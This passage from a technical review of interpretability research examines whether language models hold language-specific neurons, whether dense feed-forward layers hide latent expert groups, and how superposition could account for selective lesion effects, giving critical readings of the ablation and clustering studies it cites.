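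Replacing the activations of the English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with their average from the other languages raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats. Doing the same to the English neurons that LAPE selected caused no measurable damage.

The method assigned 93 percent of the neurons associated with Chinese to groups of several languages, most often to Chinese and Japanese together. Ablating the neurons assigned only to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by just 0.01, while ablating 232 neurons assigned to both languages raised it by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The researchers attribute this to the characters the two languages share, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes the more general claim in its title. Some "Chinese neurons" may therefore respond to a writing system more than to a language.

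### Active, but not always needed

A neuron that is active mainly on Vietnamese text is not necessarily needed to understand Vietnamese. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested this in Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Zeroing the LAPE neurons for any of these languages changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by up to 3.3 points.

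Le and Li then selected neurons by their estimated contribution to the output, using a method that distributes the output score backwards through the layers. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy in Vietnamese from 37 to 22 percent, but also lowered accuracy in English from 46 to 35 percent. For Chinese, removing the selected neurons did less damage than removing random ones. Le and Li call the neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive", which fits the Vietnamese result better than the Chinese one.

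If these neurons held a model's ability in a language, strengthening them should improve that ability. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on tasks in English and tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. During the tests, they set the activations of the target language's neurons to various values, including their average and 90th percentile in that language.

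On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, no setting improved accuracy by as much as one point. On XQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, some settings raised scores slightly and others lowered them severely. Fixing Llama's Chinese neurons at their average activation on Chinese text lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 56 to 10 percent. Training only the language-specific neurons didn't help either, and gave much the same results as training random ones. Mondal and colleagues suspect that these neurons also carry information needed for the task, and that the new values overwrite it.

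They also conclude that setting the neurons to zero doesn't significantly degrade performance, but their results differ between the two tests. Zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered accuracy on XNLI by at most 1.5 points, but it lowered the exact-match score on XQuAD by 9 to 33 points. An XNLI answer is one of three labels, while an XQuAD answer is text in the target language, so the difference would make sense if the neurons matter more for producing a language than for understanding it.

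### Into a shared representation and back

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, proposed that a model handles a question in three stages. The first layers convert the question into a shared, largely English representation. The middle layers solve the task in that representation, using attention to reason and feed-forward layers to supply knowledge from many languages. The last layers convert the result back into the question's original language.

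The idea came from applying the model's final output matrix to its internal vectors at every layer, which shows what words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. For questions in languages other than English, the words were mostly non-English in the first layers, mostly English in the middle layers, and mostly non-English again in the last layers.

Zhao and colleagues tested the account by removing neurons from one stage at a time. They counted any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention, and selected the ones whose removal changed a layer's output on every document in a language. Removing these neurons from the first layers of Mistral 7B lowered XQuAD scores by 0.9 points in English and 7.4 in other languages. Removing them from the middle layers lowered scores by 3.9 points in English and 8.7 in the other languages. In Vicuna 7B, removing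 them from the middle layers lowered English scores about as much as scores in the other languages. This would be expected if all languages shared the middle layers, but the researchers had chosen the boundaries between the stages by testing on the Chinese part of XQuAD.

Their most dramatic result is harder to interpret. Removing about 0.13 percent of all neurons lowered Vicuna's average score for summaries in four languages from 26.6 to 0.4, while removing random neurons had no effect. But they selected neurons for one language at a time, so a neuron that every language depends on would also be selected. When they spared neurons associated with English and removed only selected neurons in the last layers, scores for summaries in other languages fell by just 1.1 points.

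Unlike Mondal and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues improved a model by training its language-specific neurons, using 400 Wikipedia documents in the target language. Average scores rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili. Scores in English rose by 3.5 points, more than in any of those languages, even though the training used no English text. This suggests that the neurons are also used in processing English, but Zhao and colleagues take it as evidence that neurons are clearly divided between languages.

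A shared representation need not be English. The output matrix used to read words off a model's vectors may itself favour English words. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared this method with one that looks only at where a vector lies relative to each language's vectors, and found that reading off words gives more weight to English. The dominant language also varies between models. Zhao and colleagues found that it was Chinese in a version of Llama adapted to Chinese, and Tang and colleagues found several dominant languages in BLOOM, whose training text is spread more evenly across languages.

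### Transfer neurons

If models convert languages into a shared representation, some neurons should do the converting. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for them in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian. For each layer, they computed the centre of a language's vectors by averaging over 1,000 sentences. They computed a shared centre by averaging those sentences with their English translations. A neuron's score is the average of

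cos(x + hᵢvᵢ, c) − cos(x, c)

Here x is the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer adds to it, hᵢvᵢ is what neuron i adds, and c is one of the centres. A high score means the neuron moves the stream towards that centre. Tezuka and Inoue looked in layers 1 to 20 for inward neurons, which move the stream towards the shared centre, and in layers 21 to 32 for outward neurons, which move it towards the centre of one language.

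Normally, the middle layers represent a sentence and its translation much more similarly than two unrelated sentences. Switching off the top 1,000 inward neurons in Llama 3 8B, about 0.2 percent of the total, greatly reduced this difference, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The researchers selected the inward neurons for moving vectors towards a common centre, not for matching translations, so the result supports the hypothesis.

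Inward neurons are mostly not specific to one language. The Dutch and Italian lists share about 857 of their 1,000 neurons, and even the Japanese and Dutch lists share about 561. Outward neurons overlap less and respond more selectively to their own language. An inward neuron can serve many languages because it moves text from any of them towards the same place, but outward neurons must move it in different directions to produce Japanese and Italian words. Tezuka and Inoue think it highly likely that some of the language-specific neurons in earlier studies are outward neurons.

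Switching off the inward neurons also makes Llama 3 8B worse at answering questions, but the differences between languages fit the account less well. On questions the model had answered fairly well, its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, but only by 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Italian and Dutch should depend least on the conversion, because they already lie close to English in the model. The neurons may therefore have other functions in answering questions.

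### Features that track the language of the context

A neuron may help represent several unrelated things, so Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) searched for language-specific directions in the residual stream instead in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small separate networks that learn to rebuild each vector from a few directions out of a large set. They scored each direction, or feature, by its average activation in one language minus its average across nine others.

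In most languages, one feature stood out clearly from the rest. They removed the top two features for a language by subtracting the part of the stream that lies along each direction:

x′ = x − (d · x)d

where d has length 1. This raised the loss in that language far more than in others. In some layers, removing the two top French features together did more damage to French than the sum of removing each alone. In six layers, though, one of these was also among the top two Spanish features.

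These features respond to the language of the surrounding text as well as to the current word. When Deng and colleagues put a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature was more active on the noun than when the noun stood alone, and the noun's own language feature was less active. Both changes were larger in the deeper layers. This sensitivity to context could help a model continue in Spanish after a French word.

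### A double dissociation in five of seventeen models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested how well Chinese and English separate in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used 44 pairs of translated sentences, 32 to find language-specific neurons and 12 to test them. They ranked neurons by activation times gradient, much as in attribution patching, and set the top ones to zero.

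Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose by 10.7 nats per token on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. The increase on the Chinese sentence means the model gave each correct token a probability about 44,000 times lower on average. But removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five models, so only those five showed a double dissociation.

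The sum of the two differences is positive in every model, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Chinese neurons contribute 9.8 and the English neurons −0.7, so the total is clearly positive even though lesioning the English neurons harmed Chinese slightly more than English.

The pattern also depended on how the researchers ranked the neurons. When they repeated the test in nine models, using the neurons whose activation differed most between the languages, Chinese and English neurons each had a selective effect in seven. Wu and colleagues describe the asymmetry as reversed, but the equal counts suggest that it disappeared. They conclude only that some language-specific structure exists in most models.

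In their table, the effect of the Chinese lesion was at most 3.3 in all seven Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and at least 4.6 in the ten others. Chinese may be easier to separate in models that were trained mainly on other languages and have to convert it, whereas Qwen may process Chinese with more of the neurons it uses for everything else. Different tokenizers could also produce this gap, since losses per token aren't directly comparable when one model splits Chinese text into more tokens than another.

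### A shared core, compared with the brain

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) divided individual weights, not neurons, into shared and language-specific sets. They trained six models further on novels in English, Chinese and French, and scored each weight by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients. The shared core was the 1 percent of weights with the highest combined score, and the weights specific to a language were those that ranked much higher for it than for the other two.

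Setting the core to zero in Qwen2.5 7B raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The language-specific lesions did more limited damage, and the model's vectors for the three languages remained separate.

The researchers then used the models to predict brain activity in 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 60 percent on average. Language-specific lesions had smaller effects, mostly on predictions for speakers of the matching language. The English lesion also affected predictions for French speakers, and vice versa, more than either lesion affected predictions for Chinese speakers. Cui and colleagues describe this as a shared backbone with embedded specializations, and say it does not require a separate stream for each language.

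The brain data are weaker evidence than they seem. A model without its core can hardly process text, so its predictions of brain activity would probably get worse whatever the core normally does, as Cui and colleagues partly concede. The matching effects are also unsurprising. The model received Chinese text when predicting the brain activity of Chinese listeners, so a lesion that impairs its processing of Chinese should impair those predictions too. The language-specific weights may also reflect the novels, which differed between languages. The contrast between the shared and specific lesions is still informative about the models, because removing 1 percent of the weights can disable every language or mainly one, depending on which weights are removed.

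### Converters or separate processors

The evidence fits a shared system, with neurons that convert each language into and out of it, better than it fits a complete processor for a language such as Chinese. This is especially true for output, where switching on language-specific neurons changes the language of an answer but leaves its quality much the same. A complete Chinese processor would read a question in Chinese, work out the answer and write it, so removing it should take away the model's ability to understand Chinese as well as to write it.

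Language-specific neurons aren't confined to the first and last layers. Zhao and colleagues found fewer of them in the middle attention layers but about the same number throughout the feed-forward layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also found them throughout a model. Some seem to have narrow functions, such as responding to Arabic prefixes, and no single neuron controlled the output language. Tezuka and Inoue found that Japanese and Korean never fully merge with the shared representation, even in the middle layers.

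Similar representations don't have to use the same parts of a model either. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built artificial languages that shared abstract rules but differed in their surface rules. Their theory predicts that the representations of translations become most similar in the middle layers, and results from transformers trained on these languages fit this prediction well. Similarity here means that sentences have the same neighbours in each language. The languages come to share coordinates only if the training text contains enough sentences that mix them. Meanings could therefore be arranged the same way in two languages but at different coordinates, so the similarity curves of Tang and colleagues can't show by themselves that the middle layers use the same parts of the model for both.

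A converter could still be a specialist processor, since the theory's specialists include systems for perception and speech as well as thought. But it would need to be a reasonably definite group of neurons. Mondal and colleagues used two methods to select neurons for the same languages in the same models, one based on LAPE and the other on how often activations exceeded a high percentile, and got largely different neurons.

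## Recovering latent experts from dense feed-forward layers

The studies of tasks and languages started with a possible function and searched for neurons that matched it. Another line of research first sorts all the neurons of a feed-forward layer into groups, then examines what each group does. If a program can skip most of the groups on a given token and the model still performs well, each group is a latent expert, meaning that it works like an expert in a mixture-of-experts model although nobody designed it as one.

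Most researchers in this field want to reduce the computation that models need, and they judge a grouping by how much it saves. There is less evidence that the groups reflect a real division of labour, which is a separate question.

### Most neurons are inactive on most inputs

The method depends on the sparse activation that *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found in T5, a family of dense models from Google. T5 uses the ReLU activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero. In a version of T5 with 700 million parameters, 90 percent of inputs activated fewer than 5 percent of the neurons. The average share of active neurons fell with model size, from 4.2 percent in the smallest T5 to 1.5 percent in the largest, which has 3 billion parameters. In a network with random weights, about half the neurons are active, so this sparsity comes from training.

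A program could skip the inactive neurons without changing the output, but it is hard to tell which ones to skip because computing a neuron's activation is a large part of the work to be saved. Zhang and colleagues therefore predicted which groups of neurons to skip, instead of making a prediction for each neuron.

### Grouping and routing

They tried two ways of forming groups. One compares the neurons' input weights, since neurons with similar weights respond to similar inputs. The other uses a record of which neurons fire together. For each pair of neurons i and j it computes

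c(i, j) = the sum of hᵢhⱼ over all inputs

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations. The neurons then form a network with links of these strengths, and an algorithm cuts the network into groups so that the links between groups are as weak as possible.

Both methods force the groups to be the same size because equal groups are easier to process in parallel. Researchers choose that size, and it determines the number of groups, so neither number is a finding about the model. For example, with 32 neurons per group, a layer of 4,096 neurons becomes 128 groups.

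The last component is a router, a small extra network for each layer. It takes the vector x that enters the layer and predicts the sum of the positive activations in each group. The program runs the groups with the highest predictions and skips the others.

A made-up layer of eight neurons shows how this works. The table gives their activations on four words.

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
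|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flour | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| oven | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| court | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| judge | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 6 fire together on "flour" and "oven", so the link between them is 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9. Neurons 1 and 2 fire together only on "oven", so their link is 2 × 1 = 2. All the links in the layer add up to 74. Splitting the neurons into {1, 3, 6, 8} and {2, 4, 5, 7} cuts 6 of that total, while splitting them in their original order, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, would cut 51. The algorithm therefore chooses the first split.

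On "flour", the activations in the two groups sum to 8 and 0, so running only the first group gives exactly the full layer's output. On "oven", the sums are 6 and 1, so the program again runs only the first group, and the output lacks the small contribution of neuron 2.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) kept over 95 percent of the original performance while using 10 to 30 percent of the feed-forward parameters. When the 700-million-parameter T5 used 20 percent of them, its average score on ten datasets fell 1.5 points from 87.2. Briefly retraining the output weights reduced the drop to 0.3 points.

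### The comparison with random groups

They also tried the method with groups formed without regard to the neurons' behaviour, by cutting each layer in its original order, which is arbitrary. The table compares these with the co-activation groups when 20 percent of the neurons are used. The three tests are judging sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and reading comprehension.

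| Groups | Basis for choosing among them | Sentiment | Inference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | True sums of activations | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Co-activation | True sums of activations | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random | Trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Co-activation | Trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | Weights of one member | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
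| Co-activation | Weights of one member | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

With a trained router, random groups still keep 92 to 98 percent of the full model's score. Sparsity explains much of this. If 2 percent of neurons are active and scattered at random, about half of all groups of 32 contain no active neuron. A good router can skip those groups without changing the layer's output, and among the rest it can keep the ones with the strongest activations. Most of the main result would therefore hold even in a layer whose neurons did not form groups.

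The last two rows are better evidence of structure. For these, the program picked one neuron at random from each group and scored the whole group by how well that neuron's input weights matched x. With random groups, the model then did little better than guessing on inference and reading, as expected, because one neuron carries no information about 31 unrelated ones. In the co-activation groups, one neuron predicted the others fairly well, so neurons that fired together on the training texts evidently also fire together on new ones.

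### Activation functions that rarely output zero

Few current models use T5's activation function. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common gated design in recent language models is SwiGLU, which Llama 3 and Qwen3 both use. It computes a neuron's activation as

hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and gᵢ and uᵢ are two lists of learned weights. SiLU turns −1 into about −0.27 and −5 into about −0.03 instead of zero. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that 94.8 percent of values were exactly zero with the classic function and 0.0002 percent with SiLU.

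Near-zero values are still common. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) found that about 70 percent of the inputs to SiLU in Llama 2 were negative, which leaves the outputs close to zero. But multiplying a small value by the second factor, uᵢ · x, can make it significant, and thousands of small contributions can add up. Skipping neurons in these models always changes the output somewhat.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem in BERT, an older model with a similarly smooth function, by replacing that function with the classic one and training for 400 more steps. For SwiGLU models, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, measured how much sparsity there is to exploit. For each token, they kept only the half of the neurons with the largest absolute SiLU values. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 72.8 to 68.2 in Llama 3 8B and from 75.2 to 72.9 in Qwen2.5 7B. T5 lost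 less with only a fifth of its neurons in use, but the tests were easier and it had been trained specifically for them.

### Groups for word senses, facts and tasks

Saving computation is little evidence of what the groups do, so Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested their functions in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*. They used 529 pairs of word senses, 39 kinds of fact, such as whether a relation holds between two things, and 8 language tasks, each framed as a distinction between two classes of text. They scored each neuron by how well its highest activation in a text predicted the class, and treated the top 1 percent in each layer as specialized for that distinction.

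They then used MoEfication to divide each feed-forward layer of T5's encoder into 16 groups, leaving the computation unchanged. They counted a group as functional if it held significantly more of the specialized neurons than expected by chance (p < 0.001). The table gives the share of groups that met this criterion.

| | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
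| Trained model, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained model, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

In the middle row, a quarter of the random groups passed the test for word senses because the same neurons are often good at many distinctions, so a group that happens to contain a few of them scores well on all. Against that baseline, the evidence for specialized groups is modest for word senses and strong for tasks.

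The researchers didn't apply MoEfication to the untrained model for comparison. MoEfication groups neurons that respond alike, and such neurons will also be good at the same distinctions, so the grouping would produce some concentration even if training hadn't organized the layer.

They also tested the groups by adding noise to their activations. This time they divided each layer into 96 groups and ranked them by how well their neurons predicted the answers on four tasks combined. Adding noise to the top 10 percent of groups in the last four layers, about 3 percent of the groups in the model, reduced average accuracy by nearly 30 percent, to about the level of guessing. Accuracy also fell on five tasks that they had not used for the ranking.

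When Zhang and colleagues disturbed more than about 6 percent of the neurons, disturbing whole groups did more harm than disturbing the same number of the best individual neurons. They infer that the neurons in a group cooperate. That is plausible, but they ranked the groups on several tasks combined, so the result concerns groups that matter for tasks in general. It doesn't show that damage to one group impairs one task and spares another.

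### When the grouping appears

Zhang and colleagues (2023) then trained a T5 from scratch. At each saved checkpoint they ranked the groups in a layer by how well they predicted each distinction, and correlated this ranking with the one from the previous checkpoint. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15 percent of training for groups, but only after about 75 percent for single neurons. They conclude that the model first develops a coarse modular structure and that each neuron's function stabilizes later.

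An average over many neurons is bound to be steadier than a single neuron, so the researchers also tested random groups and found that these too settled later than the MoEfication groups. However, they took the grouping from the finished model and applied it to the earlier checkpoints. The neurons that end up together had stable joint rankings early on, but a clustering algorithm run at 15 percent of training might have grouped them differently.

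Tasks may share some neurons even before training. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, applied Han and colleagues' attribution method at every early training step of a 410-million-parameter model. Before the first step, when all the weights were random, two determiner-noun agreement tasks, one with regular nouns and one with irregular nouns, already shared 15 percent of their top neurons, compared with 1 percent for random sets of that size. The two tasks use nearly the same sentences, and similar inputs activate similar sets of neurons even in an untrained network.

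Training then raised the overlap to between 53 and 61 percent within about 80 steps, mostly in two sudden jumps. For this pair, at least, learning added far more overlap than was there at the start. The physical reasoning tasks, which the model was not yet learning, overlapped with each other barely more than with tasks from other domains.

### Fine-tuning with the recovered groups

If the groups are real, using them might help a model learn. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) tested this in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* with a method they call Emergent Mixture-of-Experts. They split one or two feed-forward layers of a model into groups, usually 64, by clustering the neurons' input weights. They used the average of each group's input weights as its router, so the model gained no new parameters. Then they fine-tuned the model with a quarter or half of the groups active on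 each token.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the average score on eight language tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1 in BERT-Large and from 84.6 to 85.5 in GPT-2 XL. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 2 7B improved from 47.0 to 47.6 and a Llama model with 30 billion parameters from 56.2 to 57.1. The largest gain, from an average of 65.7 to 73.3, came when a T5 model learned six small tasks together.

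The benefit came from activating only some of the groups during training. When Qiu and colleagues merged the groups back into an ordinary layer after fine-tuning, the model kept its improvement. A model fine-tuned normally gained nothing on average when they activated only some of its groups afterwards. They suggest that switching off the less relevant neurons keeps them from interfering with training, which would fit the large gain when the model learned several tasks at once.

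The researchers also ran a control that this field often omits, fine-tuning with random groups of the same size. It scored 0.11 points below ordinary fine-tuning, so sparsity alone does not explain the improvement. Most of the gains are small, though, and the researchers tried several settings for the number of active groups, a choice that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't offer. The method also works only when applied to a few layers. When they applied it to every second layer of GPT-2 XL, its average score on five tasks was slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

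### Conversions of current models

Recent methods convert dense SwiGLU models with 7 billion parameters or more. *DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) learns which neurons to group together through training instead of clustering. Each neuron has a learned score for each expert. A standard procedure turns these scores into fractional memberships by alternately rescaling them by neuron and by expert until each neuron's memberships sum to one and each expert's sum to 128. The method then rounds the memberships to a definite assignment.

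Training adjusts the assignment and the router together and leaves the model's own weights fixed. It rewards reproducing the dense model's predictions and predicting text well, and it penalizes using some experts much more than others. For Llama 3 8B, training takes under three hours on eight high-end processors.

*Spectral-MoE* (Broveak, Kubicka and Tambe, 2026) extended the method by letting the number of active experts vary between layers and tokens, with a fixed total. The table shows average scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks when about 25 percent of the feed-forward neurons are active.

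| Model | Dense | DOT-MoE, weights fixed | Spectral-MoE, weights fixed | DOT-MoE, after training on 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.6 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 59.8 | 62.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 67.2 |

These losses are far larger than T5's. Bamba and colleagues write that their method keeps 90 percent of performance with half the active parameters, but that figure fits only a milder setting, where Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.3 with 62 percent of its parameters active. At the setting in the table, the models kept 75 to 80 percent of their scores before any retraining. Those percentages overstate what the models kept, because guessing would average about 37.5 on these benchmarks. The converted models kept between 53 and 61 percent of the dense models' advantage over guessing, and roughly 70 percent after training on 1.2 billion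 tokens. Llama 3 8B scored 71.0 after training on 7 billion tokens.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) also used clustering, but treated general and specialized neurons differently. They recorded SiLU values on 42 tasks and found that some neurons were highly active on nearly all of them, while others were active mainly on related tasks. The first and last layers contained mostly general neurons, and the middle layers contained many specialized ones. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the routing of a small T5, where some groups were used on over 80 percent of inputs and others on under 10 percent. Zhao and colleagues put the general neurons into an expert that is always on and clustered the rest.

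Without retraining, switching off a quarter of the network in this way lowered Llama 3 8B's average score from 72.8 to 60.4. Keeping the best half of the neurons, chosen individually for each token, had lowered it only to 68.2 on the same benchmarks. Some of this gap arises because the router has to estimate what the other method measures directly. But the gap also suggests that the neurons a token needs are scattered across many groups, so skipping a group nearly always removes useful ones.

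Much more training recovered part of the lost performance. After 200 billion tokens, a converted Qwen2.5 7B with a quarter of its experts active averaged 63.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 72.5 for the dense model. After that much training, it is hard to tell whether the experts are groups of neurons that the dense model already had or groups that the further training produced.

### A partition algorithm always returns a partition

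An algorithm told to divide a layer into 128 equal groups of neurons can do so for any layer, so the groups alone are not evidence that the layer contains experts. For example, there are 35 ways to divide eight neurons into two groups of four, and one of them will always cut the fewest links, even if the activations are random numbers. Any grouping will also reproduce the layer when the groups' outputs are added together, because the layer is a sum over its neurons. *MLPMoE* (2025) uses this property to cut layers into consecutive slices without clustering, and the slices add up to exactly the original output.

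Success at saving computation doesn't settle the question either, because sparsity produces savings even with random groups. DOT-MoE's success is especially hard to interpret because its training optimizes the assignment of neurons to experts together with a new router. That is a sensible way to build an efficient model but a poor way to find out how the original was organized. Bamba and colleagues show that the outputs of different experts form separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot, but the outputs of arbitrary groups would probably separate as well, since each group would contain different neurons, which add different vectors to the residual stream.

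Comparing real groups with random ones answers part of the objection, provided that both get an equally good router. The comparison clearly shows that it matters which neurons or heads are grouped together. With equally good routers, real groups in T5 beat random ones by 1 to 4 points. In the last layer of Llama 2 7B, Bamba and colleagues measured the output's error relative to the original when 10 of 86 experts were active. It was 10.6 with random groups, 0.61 with groups based on co-activation and 0.29 with their own groups. They also grouped attention heads in Qwen2.5 7B. With half the heads active, learned groups scored 64.1, while random groups with a trained router scored 46.2.

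That is still compatible with a layer in which similarity between neurons varies smoothly, without boundaries. Dividing an evenly populated region into compact districts is far more convenient than grouping houses at random, but the districts are still arbitrary. If a layer had natural groups, some number of groups would probably fit it better than others. After the same amount of retraining, DOT-MoE scored 67.7 on Qwen2.5 7B with 8 large experts and 67.2 with 148 small ones, and the difference was less than a point for each of the two Llama models. The number might also matter less if natural groups were nested inside one another, but these results show no sign of a preferred division.

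Stability would be a more direct test. If the groups exist, clustering activations from two different sets of texts should produce nearly the same groups, and so should clustering by weights and clustering by co-activation. The MoEfication and DOT-MoE papers report no such comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that their algorithm cut less than a thousandth of the links in the layers of T5 that generate the answer, whereas random groups would cut about 99 percent. But they measured this on sentiment judgements, where the answer is a single word. Those layers may have had so few active neurons that almost any algorithm could have grouped them together.

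Another useful control is to run the same clustering where there are no real groups to find. A researcher could use an untrained model, as *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) does when testing whether neurons in Mistral 7B are separable, or shuffle each neuron's activations across inputs, which preserves how often the neuron fires but removes any tendency to fire with others. If the trained model's groups are real, they should be much more cohesive than the control's.

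None of these tests would show what a group is for. To find out, a researcher would have to ablate one group at a time and compare the effect with that of ablating a random group that is just as large and active. Han and colleagues did something close to this for their domains, but they selected neurons by task and didn't test whether those neurons fire together. Nobody in the work described here has checked whether the neuron groups for language or physical reasoning match any of the latent experts.

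### Models with experts by design

Zhang and colleagues (2023) also ran their test of functions on Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model that resembles T5 but has separate experts from the start, with no subjects assigned to them by its designers. Of these experts, 35 percent were functional for word senses, 26 percent for facts and 22 percent for tasks, compared with 34, 21 and 12 percent of the groups recovered from T5. Only the share for tasks was clearly higher, and built-in experts may not be the reason, because the two models differ in other ways as well.

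Other researchers choose the specialties in advance. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided a language model into four modules modelled on brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They first trained each module on material selected for it, then trained the modules together. The boundaries of the modules are therefore known, and an experimenter can switch off the social module without searching for it. Because this training produced the specialization, it is not evidence that a dense model develops the same four parts on its own.

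## Features spread over shared neurons

The studies described so far lesion or group neurons, or coordinates of the residual stream, as if these were the parts of a model. Many interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their answers, have doubted that these are the right parts. They think that training specializes directions in activation space, and that each neuron contributes to many directions. If so, the "language neurons" would be those on which language features have their largest components, but they would also carry parts of features for arithmetic or for other people's moods.

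### More features than neurons

For each token, a layer with m neurons produces m activations, which are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in this space that represents something, such as the text being in French. The direction may match a single neuron, as (1, 0, 0, …) does, or combine hundreds of neurons in fixed proportions.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Nick Cammarata, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, 2026).

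Superposition would explain such neurons. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave the idea its standard form in their 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then rebuild them. When the features were often active together, a network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

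A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Directions that aren't exactly perpendicular interfere, because measuring one also picks up some of the others. But if most features are absent most of the time, the interference is usually small, and a nonlinear function can remove much of it.

This account can explain most of the evidence in the earlier studies. A neuron responds selectively if its largest components belong to features of one kind, and removing it then hurts one task more than others. Two tasks share neurons if their features do. Because a feature may have small components on almost any neuron, the overlap between domains should also grow as researchers include less influential neurons, and Han and colleagues found that it does.

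### A selective lesion without a specialized neuron

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). (Negative activations are possible in the gated layers of recent models.) To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. If only the second feature is active, at strength 1, its reading is (−0.5)² + 0.87², or about 1. If the first neuron is set to zero, the reading drops to 0.87², or about 0.75.

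| Active feature | Activations | Reading, intact | Neuron 1 set to zero | Neuron 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Removing neuron 1 eliminates the reading for feature 1 but reduces the readings for features 2 and 3 by only a quarter each. An experimenter would probably call it the neuron for feature 1, although it contributes to all three. Removing neuron 2 leaves feature 1 intact and reduces the other two readings by three quarters each, so the two lesions even produce a double dissociation between features 1 and 2.

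The pattern depends on how the features line up with the neurons. Turning all three directions by 45 degrees leaves the angles between them unchanged, but removing neuron 1 now costs them 50, 93 and 7 percent of their readings. In general, if a feature has a direction d of length 1, removing a set of neurons G reduces its reading by the share

s(G) = the sum of dᵢ² over the neurons i in G

The squares add up to 1 over the whole layer, which limits how much this account can explain. If a feature were spread evenly over its layer, removing 0.1 percent of the neurons would reduce its reading by 0.1 percent. Han and colleagues selected that share of neurons and got substantial, selective losses of accuracy, even when they replaced the neurons' activations with zeros or average values in Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy need not fall in proportion to a reading, but features spread evenly over all the neurons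 would be very unlikely to produce these losses. The features behind these tasks must be concentrated on relatively few neurons, even if those neurons also serve other features.

### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

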